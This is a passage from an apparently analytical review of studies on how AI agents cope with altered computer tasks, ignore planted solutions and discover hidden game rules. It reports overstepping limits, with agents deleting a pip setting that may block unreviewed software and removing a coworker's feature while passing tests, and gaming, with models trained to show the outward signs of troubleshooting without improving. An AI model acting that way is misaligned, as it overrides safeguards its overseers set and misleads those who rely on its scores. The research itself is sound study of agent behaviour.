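| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Half altered, unpaired, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half altered, paired, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
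| The same, naming the intent of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training raised scores on both original and altered tasks but widened the gap between them. Singh and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't teach a model to adapt. That seems right for GRPO, since the model still passed altered tasks only a fifth as often as original ones. The conclusion fits ECHO less well, because ECHO nearly doubled that ratio and scored almost as high on altered tasks as the models trained on them. Perhaps a model that has learned to predict the terminal's output is quicker to detect when the output is wrong. All the training on altered tasks used GRPO, so it remains unknown whether training on them with ECHO would work better than either method alone.

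Training on altered tasks more than doubled the score on new ones compared with ordinary GRPO, without lowering the score on the original tasks. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% with paired training. The gain was much smaller on the second task set, where Qwen3-8B rose from 2.7% to at most 5.0%.

GPT-5.5 devised the changes in both the training tasks and the test tasks. The trained models may have become better at troubleshooting, or they may have learned the kinds of changes GPT-5.5 tends to make, such as replacing tools with impostors and choosing unexpected settings. Testing them on faults from another source would help decide between these explanations. One such source is the set of training tasks in *Agent-Reflex* (2026), which imitate real failures that the researchers found by running agents on nine public benchmarks and collecting 24,510 error messages.

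The last row of the table shows the effect of a modified prompt that requires the model to state, before each command, whether it means to execute a plan, inspect something, diagnose a problem, revise its approach or verify a result. Giving this prompt to a model that had already finished the paired training raised its score on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the prompt from the beginning raised the score to 37.9%.

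The prompt also contains advice, such as to diagnose or revise when a command fails or an assumption turns out to be false. Some of the improvement may come from this advice rather than from labeling intentions. Testing a prompt with the advice but no labels would show how much.

Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was less successful. A model can evidently learn to produce the outward signs of troubleshooting without getting better at it. When one scheme gave extra credit for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, the model followed up 88.2% of failures with a step labelled as diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and the score on altered tasks dropped to 25.1%. Another scheme rewarded checking the result. The model checked far more often but then declared the task complete in only 0.3% of runs. Two of the three schemes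 raised the score on altered tasks, but by less than a point, which may well be chance.

### Improvisation or system administration?

Most of the published repairs are routine for a competent administrator. The agents switched off a stray setting, decoded a file, or removed a line from a configuration file. In one task, a script wouldn't start because of an invisible character in its first line. GPT-5.4-mini never looked for the character and ran the script through the command interpreter `bash`, which ignores that line. This is a workaround, since the agent reached its goal without fixing the fault, but it is also standard advice for a script that won't start. These repairs were very probably in the training data, even though the instructions didn't contain them.

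AGNI may also exclude the changes that call for an unusual idea, because it discards any change that GPT-5.5 fails to overcome in eight attempts. A stronger model can still score higher by being more reliable, but GPT-5.5 has solved every task in the set at least once. Like MUTATE, the set contains no impossible tasks.

The sixth step leaves little room for another kind of resourcefulness, which is choosing a plan that never depends on the changed component. In a real office, that would often be the best plan. AGNI rejected any altered task that GPT-5.5 ever passed without having to respond to the change. As a result, no more than 2.7% of any model's successful runs on altered tasks avoided the changed component altogether. An agent can still abandon the component after running into trouble, as GPT-5.4-mini did with `nohup`.

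No people attempted these tasks, so it's hard to say how good a score of 75% is. In *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi and colleagues, 2026), people without special expertise completed over 80% of a different set of tasks in environments unfamiliar to agents. That figure can't be used as a human baseline here, because AGNI's tasks require command-line knowledge that most people lack. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes clearly plausible in real systems, but it had also invented them.

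AGNI's graders check only what the original task asked for, so they could miss damage an agent does elsewhere. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed a bug and passed all 39 original tests, but it deleted a feature that a coworker had just added.

As in ToolMaze, an agent can also pass by bypassing an obstacle it should have respected. One altered task is to repair `pip`, the program that installs Python packages. AGNI added a line to `pip`'s configuration that stops it from looking for packages online, and the successful agent deleted the line. This was reasonable because the user had asked for a working installer. But company administrators may use the same line to keep unreviewed software off their computers, and an agent that deleted it in that case would pass the same tests.

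## Ready-made solutions that agents see and ignore

An agent can overlook help as well as obstacles. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed a complete solution to each task somewhere the agent was likely to find it, then checked whether the agent used it. They were testing what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate relevant but unexpected observations.

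Planting a solution tests whether an agent notices useful things within reach, and a file containing the answer is among the most obviously useful. Using a planted solution isn't improvising, because someone else has already worked out the answer.

### Discovering a solution and interacting with it

The team used three existing tests. Terminal-Bench has 80 command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing bugs in real software projects, and AppWorld consists of everyday chores in simulated apps for things like mail, music and payments. For the first two, the team put a script called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. AppWorld agents control the apps through a program called `cli`, so the team added a command, `cli solution`, and documented it as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

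A run counts as a discovery if any output shows the agent that the file or command exists. It counts as an interaction if the agent then issues a command that mentions the solution, whether to read it or run it. An agent that lists its folder and sees the name `solution.sh` counts as discovering the solution without seeing its contents.

Each agent attempted each task ten times. If *c* of the ten runs interacted with the solution, the score for that task is

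interaction@*k* = 1 − C(10 − *c*, *k*) / C(10, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. This is the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs interacted. If three of the ten runs opened the file, interaction@1 is 30% and interaction@10 is 100%. The team calculates discovery in the same way, and the rates below are for single runs unless stated otherwise.

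In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to text the user's roommates and friends who weren't on Venmo, a payment app.

1. The agent ran `cli --help` and got a list of commands that included `solution`.
2. In its reasoning, it copied out the list as the "different apps" available, with `solution` between a note-taking app and one for splitting bills. It decided that it needed the phone app and opened that app's help page.
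3. It found a command for searching contacts and read the help page for that.
4. It realised that it had to log in to the phone app first, and looked up how to do so.

The agent never called `solution`. It seems to have taken it for another app.

### How often agents used what they found

The third model in the table is Cohere's Command A Reasoning, which the team had trained further on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

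| Model | Terminal-Bench: discovered / interacted | SWE-Bench: discovered / interacted | AppWorld: discovered / interacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100.0% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, trained further | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover, even under the best conditions. That is clearly true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld. But on Terminal-Bench it holds only for gpt-oss-120b, which interacted with about 46% of the solutions it discovered, while the other two models interacted with about 63%.

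The prompts also affect how to interpret these rates. AppWorld's prompt requires the agent to run `cli --help` first, so the high discovery rate there is little evidence of exploration. The Terminal-Bench prompt includes the instruction "you must investigate every file you discovered", so an agent that saw `solution.sh` and didn't open it was also disobeying its prompt. Without that instruction or any other advice to explore, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in only 23.1% of runs.

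For gpt-oss-120b, the planted solution raised the success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench. The team says these gains follow the interaction rates, but the AppWorld gain doesn't. An agent that calls the solution in 0.5% of runs can gain only about half a point from it, so most of the 2.6-point increase is probably due to chance. GLM-4.7's success rate on AppWorld fell by a point.

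On SWE-Bench, the agent interacted with the file far more often, but its score rose by only one point. It may have opened the file mostly on tasks it could already do, or read it without following it. The benefit is clearer over ten attempts, where the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 76.2% to 85.8%.

### What changed the interaction rate

The table shows the effects of reasoning effort, prompts and tools on gpt-oss-120b. Terminus and SWE-agent are two harnesses.

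| Change | Test | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort: low → medium → high | Terminal-Bench | 11.1% → 27.9% → 37.1% |
| Reasoning effort: low → medium → high | SWE-Bench | 0.8% → 5.3% → 17.4% |
| Prompt: plain → explore first → also open every file | Terminal-Bench | 23.1% → 29.3% → 37.1% |
| Editing tool added in Terminus | SWE-Bench | 17.4% → 11.3% |
| Editing tool added in SWE-agent | SWE-Bench | 16.0% → 8.4% |

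More reasoning helped agents discover more of the solutions and use a larger share of those they discovered. On Terminal-Bench, that share rose from 18% at low reasoning effort to 46% at high effort. On AppWorld, interaction with the solutions stayed near zero at every effort level. Raising the temperature had almost no effect on Terminal-Bench.

The editing tool lets an agent replace text in a file without typing a shell command. The team suspects that agents with this tool start editing without looking around first. They say that leaving the tool out roughly doubles interaction, which is true in SWE-agent but overstates the effect in Terminus.

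The editor also made agents much better at the original task. On the original SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's success rate in SWE-agent was 5.8% without the editor and 50.8% with it. This contradicts the paper's claim that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best on the original tests. The claim holds for the Terminal-Bench prompts, where telling agents to open every file gave the highest success rate on the original tasks (44.5%, against 40.0% with the plain prompt).

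To study the effect of training, the team trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained copy interacted with the solution in 3.7% of runs and the broadly trained copy in 6.3%. Over ten attempts, the rates were 26.9% and 41.5%. The AppWorld-trained copy solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but the broadly trained copy solved slightly more over ten.

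Engländer and colleagues conclude that narrow training suppresses curiosity. But on SWE-Bench, the copy trained on similar bug-fixing tasks interacted more often than the Terminal-Bench copy (21.5% against 14.8%), so training on the same kind of task doesn't always reduce interaction. The choice of examples may also matter, because the team trained every copy on only the shortest successful run for each task, and such runs are unlikely to include looking at unexpected files. Three attempts to train for curiosity directly, one of which removed files during a run and later put them back, didn't raise interaction.

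### Did the agents miss the solution or decline it?

Engländer and colleagues think agents don't recognize the solution as relevant because it lies outside their plan. They argue that in the runs models learn from, tools nearly always return what the agent expected. A model can therefore learn to look for particular information and use it without learning to respond to anything else.

Another possibility is that the agents were right to leave the solution alone. An agent might consider using it to be cheating. The prompts tell the agent to complete the task "all by yourself", which a model might interpret broadly, even though the rest of the sentence is about not asking the user for help. The definition of cheating in agent tests used by NIST, the US standards institute, also covers more than breaking rules stated in the prompt. And a careful agent might refuse to run an unexplained script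 because it could be harmful.

To look for signs of distrust, the team had GLM-4.7 judge the runs in which an agent discovered the solution but didn't interact with it. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions for three turns after each discovery. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of cases, so most of these agents didn't reach even the first stage in the AGNI study's sequence from recognition to revision.

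A model may have reasons that it doesn't write down, however, so the lack of a written comment is weak evidence that it noticed nothing. In 44.6% of gpt-oss-120b's cases on Terminal-Bench, the agent did mention the solution but moved on without planning to look at it, which fits both explanations.

A test with a different file name gives better evidence that distrust isn't why agents ignore the solution. When the team put the solution in a file called `README.md`, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost the same as for `solution.sh`. READMEs are common in software projects, and the name gives an agent no reason to suspect a trap or a test of honesty. But this result also complicates the team's explanation, because an agent that skips a README hasn't knowingly ignored an answer. It may leave most files unopened unless it expects to need them.

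Caution about running a strange script doesn't explain why agents didn't read it, since reading would also have counted as interaction. Caution also doesn't explain why agents ignored `cli solution` in AppWorld, since they could have opened its help page before deciding whether to call it, as they routinely did for other commands.

After gpt-oss-120b discovered the file on Terminal-Bench, the team sent it a general message asking whether anything it had seen might be relevant, which raised interaction from 37.1% to 53.3%. An explicit instruction at the start to find and run `solution.sh` raised interaction to 95.0%, with a success rate of 81.7%, so the agent was able to use the file. The explicit instruction both draws attention to the file and permits its use, so it can't separate the two explanations. The general message is more informative because it doesn't explicitly permit anything,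 although an agent could take it as a hint that the user wants it to use what it found.

Together, these results make inattention more likely than distrust as the main explanation, but they don't rule out an unstated reluctance to use other people's answers. Researchers could test this by telling agents in advance that they may use anything they find, without mentioning a solution. If agents still ignored the solution, lack of permission couldn't be the reason.

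Two other studies suggest that inattention is only part of the problem. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents in simulated physical environments neglected what they had observed, and they succeeded more often when researchers gave them a correct description of the situation. That fits the idea that they hadn't taken the information in. In *LiveGeo* (2026), which tests agents on geographic tasks while conditions change, some agents took the information in but didn't use it properly. In runs where agents observed every necessary event, they reported the events correctly about 75% of the time but reached the right decision only 40 to 43% of the time.

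Researchers also disagree about whether this behaviour has much to do with curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) would reserve the word for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions as they act, and choose actions partly for what they will learn. By that standard, opening `solution.sh` isn't necessarily curious, since an agent might open it just to finish the task sooner or because the prompt told it to open every file.

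### Do newer models behave differently?

The study includes one comparison between an older model and its successor. GLM-4.7 interacted with the solution more often than GLM-4.5 on Terminal-Bench (49.9% against 35.2%) but less often on AppWorld (0.3% against 2.5%).

Later models often go looking for help without being asked. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly all the recent models tested, including GLM-5.3, searched for an existing fix on hard tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 did not. The coding agents in *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) read a reference solution they could access in 77 runs and openly reported what they had found. In *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that control simulated robots, the rules allowed agents to read files describing the objects, and doing so helped. Opus read them in 115 of 179 runs on one set of tasks, and Kimi-k3 did so in 284 of 1,260 runs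 on several sets.

These results make it unlikely that agents in general are reluctant to use ready-made answers. They don't show that newer models notice unexpected help, because an agent that searches for a fix already suspects one exists. Need may also matter. Engländer and colleagues didn't block the usual way of doing their tasks, so an agent with a workable plan had little reason to look for another. An agent that can't save its report because the folder is read-only has a much better reason, and might pay more attention to its environment.

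*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other recent models on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent has to establish facts before it acts. In tasks that called for a single action, agents acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. When they acted after establishing the facts, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness. So these models usually make good use of information that the task requires them to find. It is still unclear whether they would also use a solution they weren't looking for, because nobody appears to have repeated the planted-solution experiment with them.

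## Games and simulated worlds without instructions

An agent with a workable plan has little reason to look at anything else, which may be why so many planted solutions went unused. In a game without instructions, the agent starts with no plan and has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning before it can make one.

Strictly speaking, nothing an agent does in a world without instructions is a workaround, because there is no expected procedure to depart from. But such a world is a stricter test than a blocked office task, where an agent that can't save its report still knows what files, mail and printers are for and can make a lot of progress by recalling what people usually do. A world newly built for a test offers much less to recall, so success depends more on what the agent learns while playing. An agent that can't work out how an unfamiliar system behaves probably can't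 improvise with one either.

### A game with no manual

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the test has 135 turn-based games, and people have solved all of them without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can choose from at most seven actions. No text explains the actions or the goal.

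In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe several levels of one public game, LS20. The player carries a symbol, must change it to match a target, and must then reach the goal before running out of energy. Touching one kind of marker rotates the symbol, and touching another changes its colour. Refuelling stations restore energy, but each works only once. On a later level, the rotation marker moves, so the player has to time the contact. A player can learn all this only by moving around and watching what changes.

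The score depends on how many actions the agent needs as well as on whether it wins. For each solved level it is

level score = (human actions / agent actions)².

At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. If the person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the agent gets 1% for that level. Later levels also count for more. Suppose a game has five levels and level *n* counts *n* times. An agent that clears the first two levels in as many actions as the person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 5%. An agent can therefore solve some levels and still score below 1%.

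### From half a percent to 62.7%

The table shows how the record score has changed on the standard harness, the setup ARC Prize uses to compare models. At launch, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After ARC Prize revised the results in April, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 0.50%. The Opus 4.8 score comes from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the GPT-6 Astra score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

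| Model | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, revised in April | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra's score still appears to be the highest on this harness in early October 2026.

It's hard to say how much of this rise comes from a better ability to discover rules, because the early scores may have been low for another reason. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) translated five of the games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. That suggests that Gemini had trouble reading the grid, although five games are a small sample. The Decoder takes the opposite view, that the model could evidently read the grid, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a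 harness hand-made for that game. But Claude scored 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness, which may have done part of the reading for the model in the first game.

Practice may explain some of the later scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Guanghan Ning, who runs a separate private set of puzzles, found that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

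In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since tested 18 models on 17 private games in which the player draws a path across a grid and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. Fable 5 did best, solving 24% of the levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved 23%. A run ends at the first level the agent can't solve, so Fable's score means that it got through nearly five of the twenty levels on average, not that it failed to discover the rules in three quarters of the cases. After the fifth level the grids get larger and the difficulty shifts to planning, and the agents weren't allowed to run code. Still, the results show that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't carry over to every game with hidden rules.

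### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize also ran Astra on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, where it scored 99.9%. The games were the same, but the harnesses differ in what the model retains from one action to the next. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. If Astra discovers that a refuelling station in LS20 works only once, the standard harness preserves that conclusion only if Astra writes it down.

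The argument about this began in July 2026 with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. With its earlier reasoning retained and its history condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's overall score as 38.3%, compared with an official score of 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold increase rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two comparisons may use different games.

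OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its setup. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons fair, but its co-founder François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's point. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as the report states the settings and the cost.

In September the two sides still drew different conclusions. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describing the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). TNW also objects to a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, which mixes the two harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored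 7.8%.

Astra's 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models. Its 99.9% score seems more relevant to what an agent can discover, because the adapter contains no advice about the games and a working agent would normally keep its reasoning too. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000. The claim of human parity needs a little care because it rests on Astra using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and the median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten.

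Other evidence suggests that short notes are a poor substitute for the full history. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, compared one agent that played eight rounds in a hidden-rule world with a chain of eight agents that played one round each and passed on a 300-character note. Depending on the model, the notes lost between 19% and 48% of what an agent gained from its history. When the writer of each note could read the record of all earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of that loss. An agent that has seen only the first round can't write down a rule that takes several rounds to see, and later agents don't have the earlier records they would need to work it out.

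### Choosing experiments, stating rules and using them

An agent can fail in such a world by running uninformative experiments, drawing the wrong conclusions from the results, or being unable to apply its conclusions. ARC-AGI-3 gives a single score for all three steps. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately, using two artificial worlds that come with a manual. The manual is wrong in many places, so an agent that trusts it will fail.

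AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 rules for an agent to discover. For example, the command SHATTER multiplies numbers. The agent gets ten worked examples, then has four rounds to try out programs, with up to twelve calls per round. After each round, it states the rules it has inferred and attempts 70 new tasks without being able to run anything. AlienLogic is similar but has 24 altered rules of logical proof.

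In AlienCode, the median score of the ten models was 67.4% when they designed their own experiments and 5.7% when they all received the same preset ones. Zhang and colleagues also replayed to each model the experiments from the best of its three runs, so that it saw the same results without choosing what to test. The median then fell to 41.2%, which they take as evidence that designing an experiment helps a model learn from it. That may be true, but the best run probably also owed something to luck in interpreting the results, which a replay wouldn't reproduce. Three replays of the same experiments to one model, Hy4 preview, ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. In AlienLogic, replaying the experiments made almost no difference.

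Even when a model had correctly stated every rule that an AlienCode task needed, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time. Two runs by Kimi K3 show how this can happen. The task was to write a function that returns the last item of a list.

1. The command PLUCK fetches an item by its position. The manual counts positions from zero, but the language counts from one, with the odd result that position 0 gives the last item.
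2. Kimi therefore needed to write a 0. The language changes every whole number by XOR, an operation on binary digits in which a number combined with itself gives 0. Outside a function it combines numbers with 27, and inside a function with 53.
3. In one run Kimi wrote 53, which the language read as 0, and the program worked.
4. In the other run it wrote 27, which gives 0 only outside a function. The language read 46, a position that didn't exist, and the program failed.

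Both runs had stated the rule about positions correctly, but the first scored 79.0% and the second scored 5.7%. Although the second had stated 22 of the 31 rules, missing one rule can make many of the others useless. Models also solved 34.6% of the tasks for which they had stated a necessary rule wrongly. The rules a model states therefore only partly show what it can do.

### When somebody supplies the rules

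The 70 games in DiG-bench hide both the rules and the winning condition, and each screen is a short string of characters. In one, the player has learned to build a bridge but meets a barrier three times as wide as the bridge. By experimenting in a practice area, the player discovers that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. The player then carries that symbol to the barrier and crosses. Several teams have tried giving agents the rules, which removes the work of discovery, so any remaining failures must come from using the rules.

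For the two ExplorationBench worlds, the table's third column gives the best of three explorations, and the fourth gives a single run in which the model received the rules and did not explore.

| Test and measure | Model | Rules hidden | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiG-bench, games won | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| WITNESS, efficiency score on five levels | Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 97.8 |
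| WITNESS, efficiency score on five levels | Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Liu's worlds, rounds that reached the goal | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.6% | 95.8% |
| AlienLogic, tasks solved | Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 96.7% |
| AlienCode, tasks solved | Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 85.2% |
| AlienCode, tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 69.5% |
| AlienCode, tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 39.0% |

DiG-bench gives the clearest result. The rules that Battleday and colleagues supplied included the winning condition but no strategy, and Gemini needed nothing more, so discovering the rules was almost the whole difficulty for that model. The same seems true of Opus 5 on the early levels of WITNESS, but not of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which could hardly use the rules when it had them. Liu reports an even larger gap between having and lacking the rules, but a large gap was certain because he accepted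 a world only if this same model usually succeeded with the rules and usually failed without them.

AlienCode is different because its rules are awkward to apply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents do better there by discovering the rules than by being told them. Their comparison favors discovery, because it compares the best of three explorations with a single run where the rules were supplied. The average exploration beat the supplied rules for only five of the ten models. Their evidence that practice helps is stronger. In 26 of 30 comparisons, agents scored higher when they received the rules after exploring than when they received them at the start, by a median of 14.5 points. Agents that explore an unfamiliar system seem to learn how to work with it as well as what its rules are.

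In a halfway case, an agent gets evidence instead of rules. In AdaExploreBench, the hidden rule changes partway through, and agents normally keep only the score that each decision earned. When Wang and colleagues also let them keep a record of past cases and the actions they had chosen, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. The agents could often infer a rule from good evidence that they hadn't gathered themselves.

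### Stopping too early

Some agents settle for a strategy that partly works. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play twenty new text games for five or ten rounds each and carry over what they learned. In one game, GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems and then gems into more valuable ones. The highest possible score is 791.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 tried one combination of high-value gems, which failed. It concluded "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. Another run used a harness that rewrites the agent's prompt after each round. After a single failure, jade with opal, the harness banned whole classes of combinations, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 81 in the second round and 83 in each of the last three.

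Agents in the altered computer tasks also repeated an action, but it kept failing, which gave them a reason to change. The GemForge agents repeated one that succeeded, and the game gave no sign that they were missing more than 300 points. An office agent that has found a clumsy way to deliver its report likewise sees no sign that a better way exists.

Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee good planning either. In Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking taboos. Opus 5 had the relevant taboos in its notes, but it gave each guest the first acceptable room and had no safe room left for the last guest. In the next round it kept some rooms in reserve.

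Li and colleagues report that top human players scored higher than any agent they tested, and suggest that people explore more broadly. The top players scored 84.3, and the best agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 81.8. But the human score is based on the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, while the agent's score averages three attempts. The average over all participants was 43.6, well below most of the agents. The evidence about exploration compares the three best players of each game with Opus 5 in older harnesses. The players reached a new personal best immediately after 13 of 39 setbacks (33%), and the agents after 52 of 238 (22%). The difference is modest, and people stop exploring early too. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, the two best players had almost or entirely stopped testing the machine by the fourth round.

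### Writing the theory down as a program

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, tries to make an agent's beliefs about a game explicit enough to check. The agent writes them as a program *P*. Given the current screen *o*, an action *a* and whatever the program has stored from earlier (*z*), it predicts the next screen *o*′ and updates what it has stored:

(*o*′, *z*′) = *P*(*z*, *o*, *a*).

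The third level of LS20 shows how this works.

1. The agent writes a program in which the symbol it carries always keeps its colour.
2. The harness replays every action so far through the program and lists each prediction that differs from what happened. The agent revises the program, ideally until the list is empty.
3. The agent sets a target, and the harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches it. This costs no moves in the real game. The target can also be a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
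4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. The program predicts an orange symbol, but the symbol turns blue. The harness drops the rest of the plan and reports the mismatch, and the agent adds a rule about colour.

On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code and 99.2% in Schema. The official scores come from different games, so these figures aren't comparable with Astra's. To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

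| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Beliefs in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check while acting | 52.4% |

Removing the check made while acting caused the largest loss. Without it, 58% of the agent's actions came after a prediction in the current plan had failed. On one level of LS20, the agent assumed that refuelling stations were reusable, continued for 42 actions after the first mismatch, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. So a good deal of Schema's benefit comes from making the agent stop when something unexpected happens, which many agents failed to do on the altered computer tasks. The results cover one model on ten games, so the ranking of the other parts may not mean much.

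Zeng and colleagues call Schema the first harness to match humans at discovering how unknown environments work. Their evidence is strongest for efficiency. With Fable 5, Schema finished every public ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer actions than the human baseline, and used 57% of the human total. But the score doesn't count computation, and Schema can try thousands of moves inside its program, which a person can't do. In MazeBench, a maze of 256 rooms, it collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms, compared with a median of 29 gems and about 137 rooms for the top fifty players. On the 21 public DiG-bench games, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort won all 21 with Schema and 19 without it. The difference was larger at medium effort, where Astra won 19 with Schema and 11 without it.

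Stronger models may also need less of this help. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules in its own shorthand, without a harness that required it to. Schema also doesn't fully solve the problem from GemForge. A program containing the rule "never combine tier-3 gems" could agree with everything the agent had seen, because the agent had stopped trying such combinations. Checking a theory against past observations can't reveal what an untried action would do.

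### Is a hidden rule an unforeseen action?

In all of these worlds, designers or their software wrote the rules before any agent arrived. An agent that learns that refuelling stations work only once has made a discovery in Boden's psychological sense, because the fact was new to the agent even though the designers already knew it. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues write about AI systems acquiring "genuinely new knowledge", the knowledge is new only to the system.

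An agent that has learned a world's rules might combine them in a way that its designers never considered, just as people play chess games that those who settled the rules didn't foresee. How much room there is for this depends on the world. In WITNESS, a program lists every possible path on a board and marks the valid ones, so the designers have a record of every solution in advance. AlienCode leaves more room. Its designers deliberately left out a command for addition, so an agent has to construct addition out of other operations. Any program that gives the right results passes, so the designers didn't have to plan every solution.

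The closest thing to a workaround in these studies comes from AlienLogic, where one altered rule lets a proof cite each premise only once. Gemini 3.8 Flash found that it could copy a premise onto a new line and cite the copy. The proof checker accepts this for simple statements, but not for statements of the form "A and B". Gemini recorded the trick in its rules as generally valid, without this exception. After the first round it had correctly identified one theorem as unprovable, but from then on it kept submitting invalid proofs of it. Its overall score fell from 61.4% to 54.3% over the second round. The trick was new to Gemini and partly useful, but the checker treats the two cases differently, which suggests that the designers had thought about copying.

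High scores can't show whether an agent improvised a workaround. An agent that uses half as many actions as a person may have found a route nobody planned, or may have taken the planned route with fewer wasted moves. An agent that exploits an oversight in a level gets the same credit as one that learns the intended rule. ARC Prize has published replays of Opus 5's attempts at the public games, so someone could check the wins for any that didn't use the mechanism the level was meant to teach.

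## An airline rulebook and a route its authors had missed

Reading an agent's runs can reveal solutions that its score doesn't show. In 2025, Anthropic read Claude Opus 4.5's runs on a customer-service test and found that the model had got passengers what they wanted in ways that were marked as failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), released with the model in November, describes what happened.

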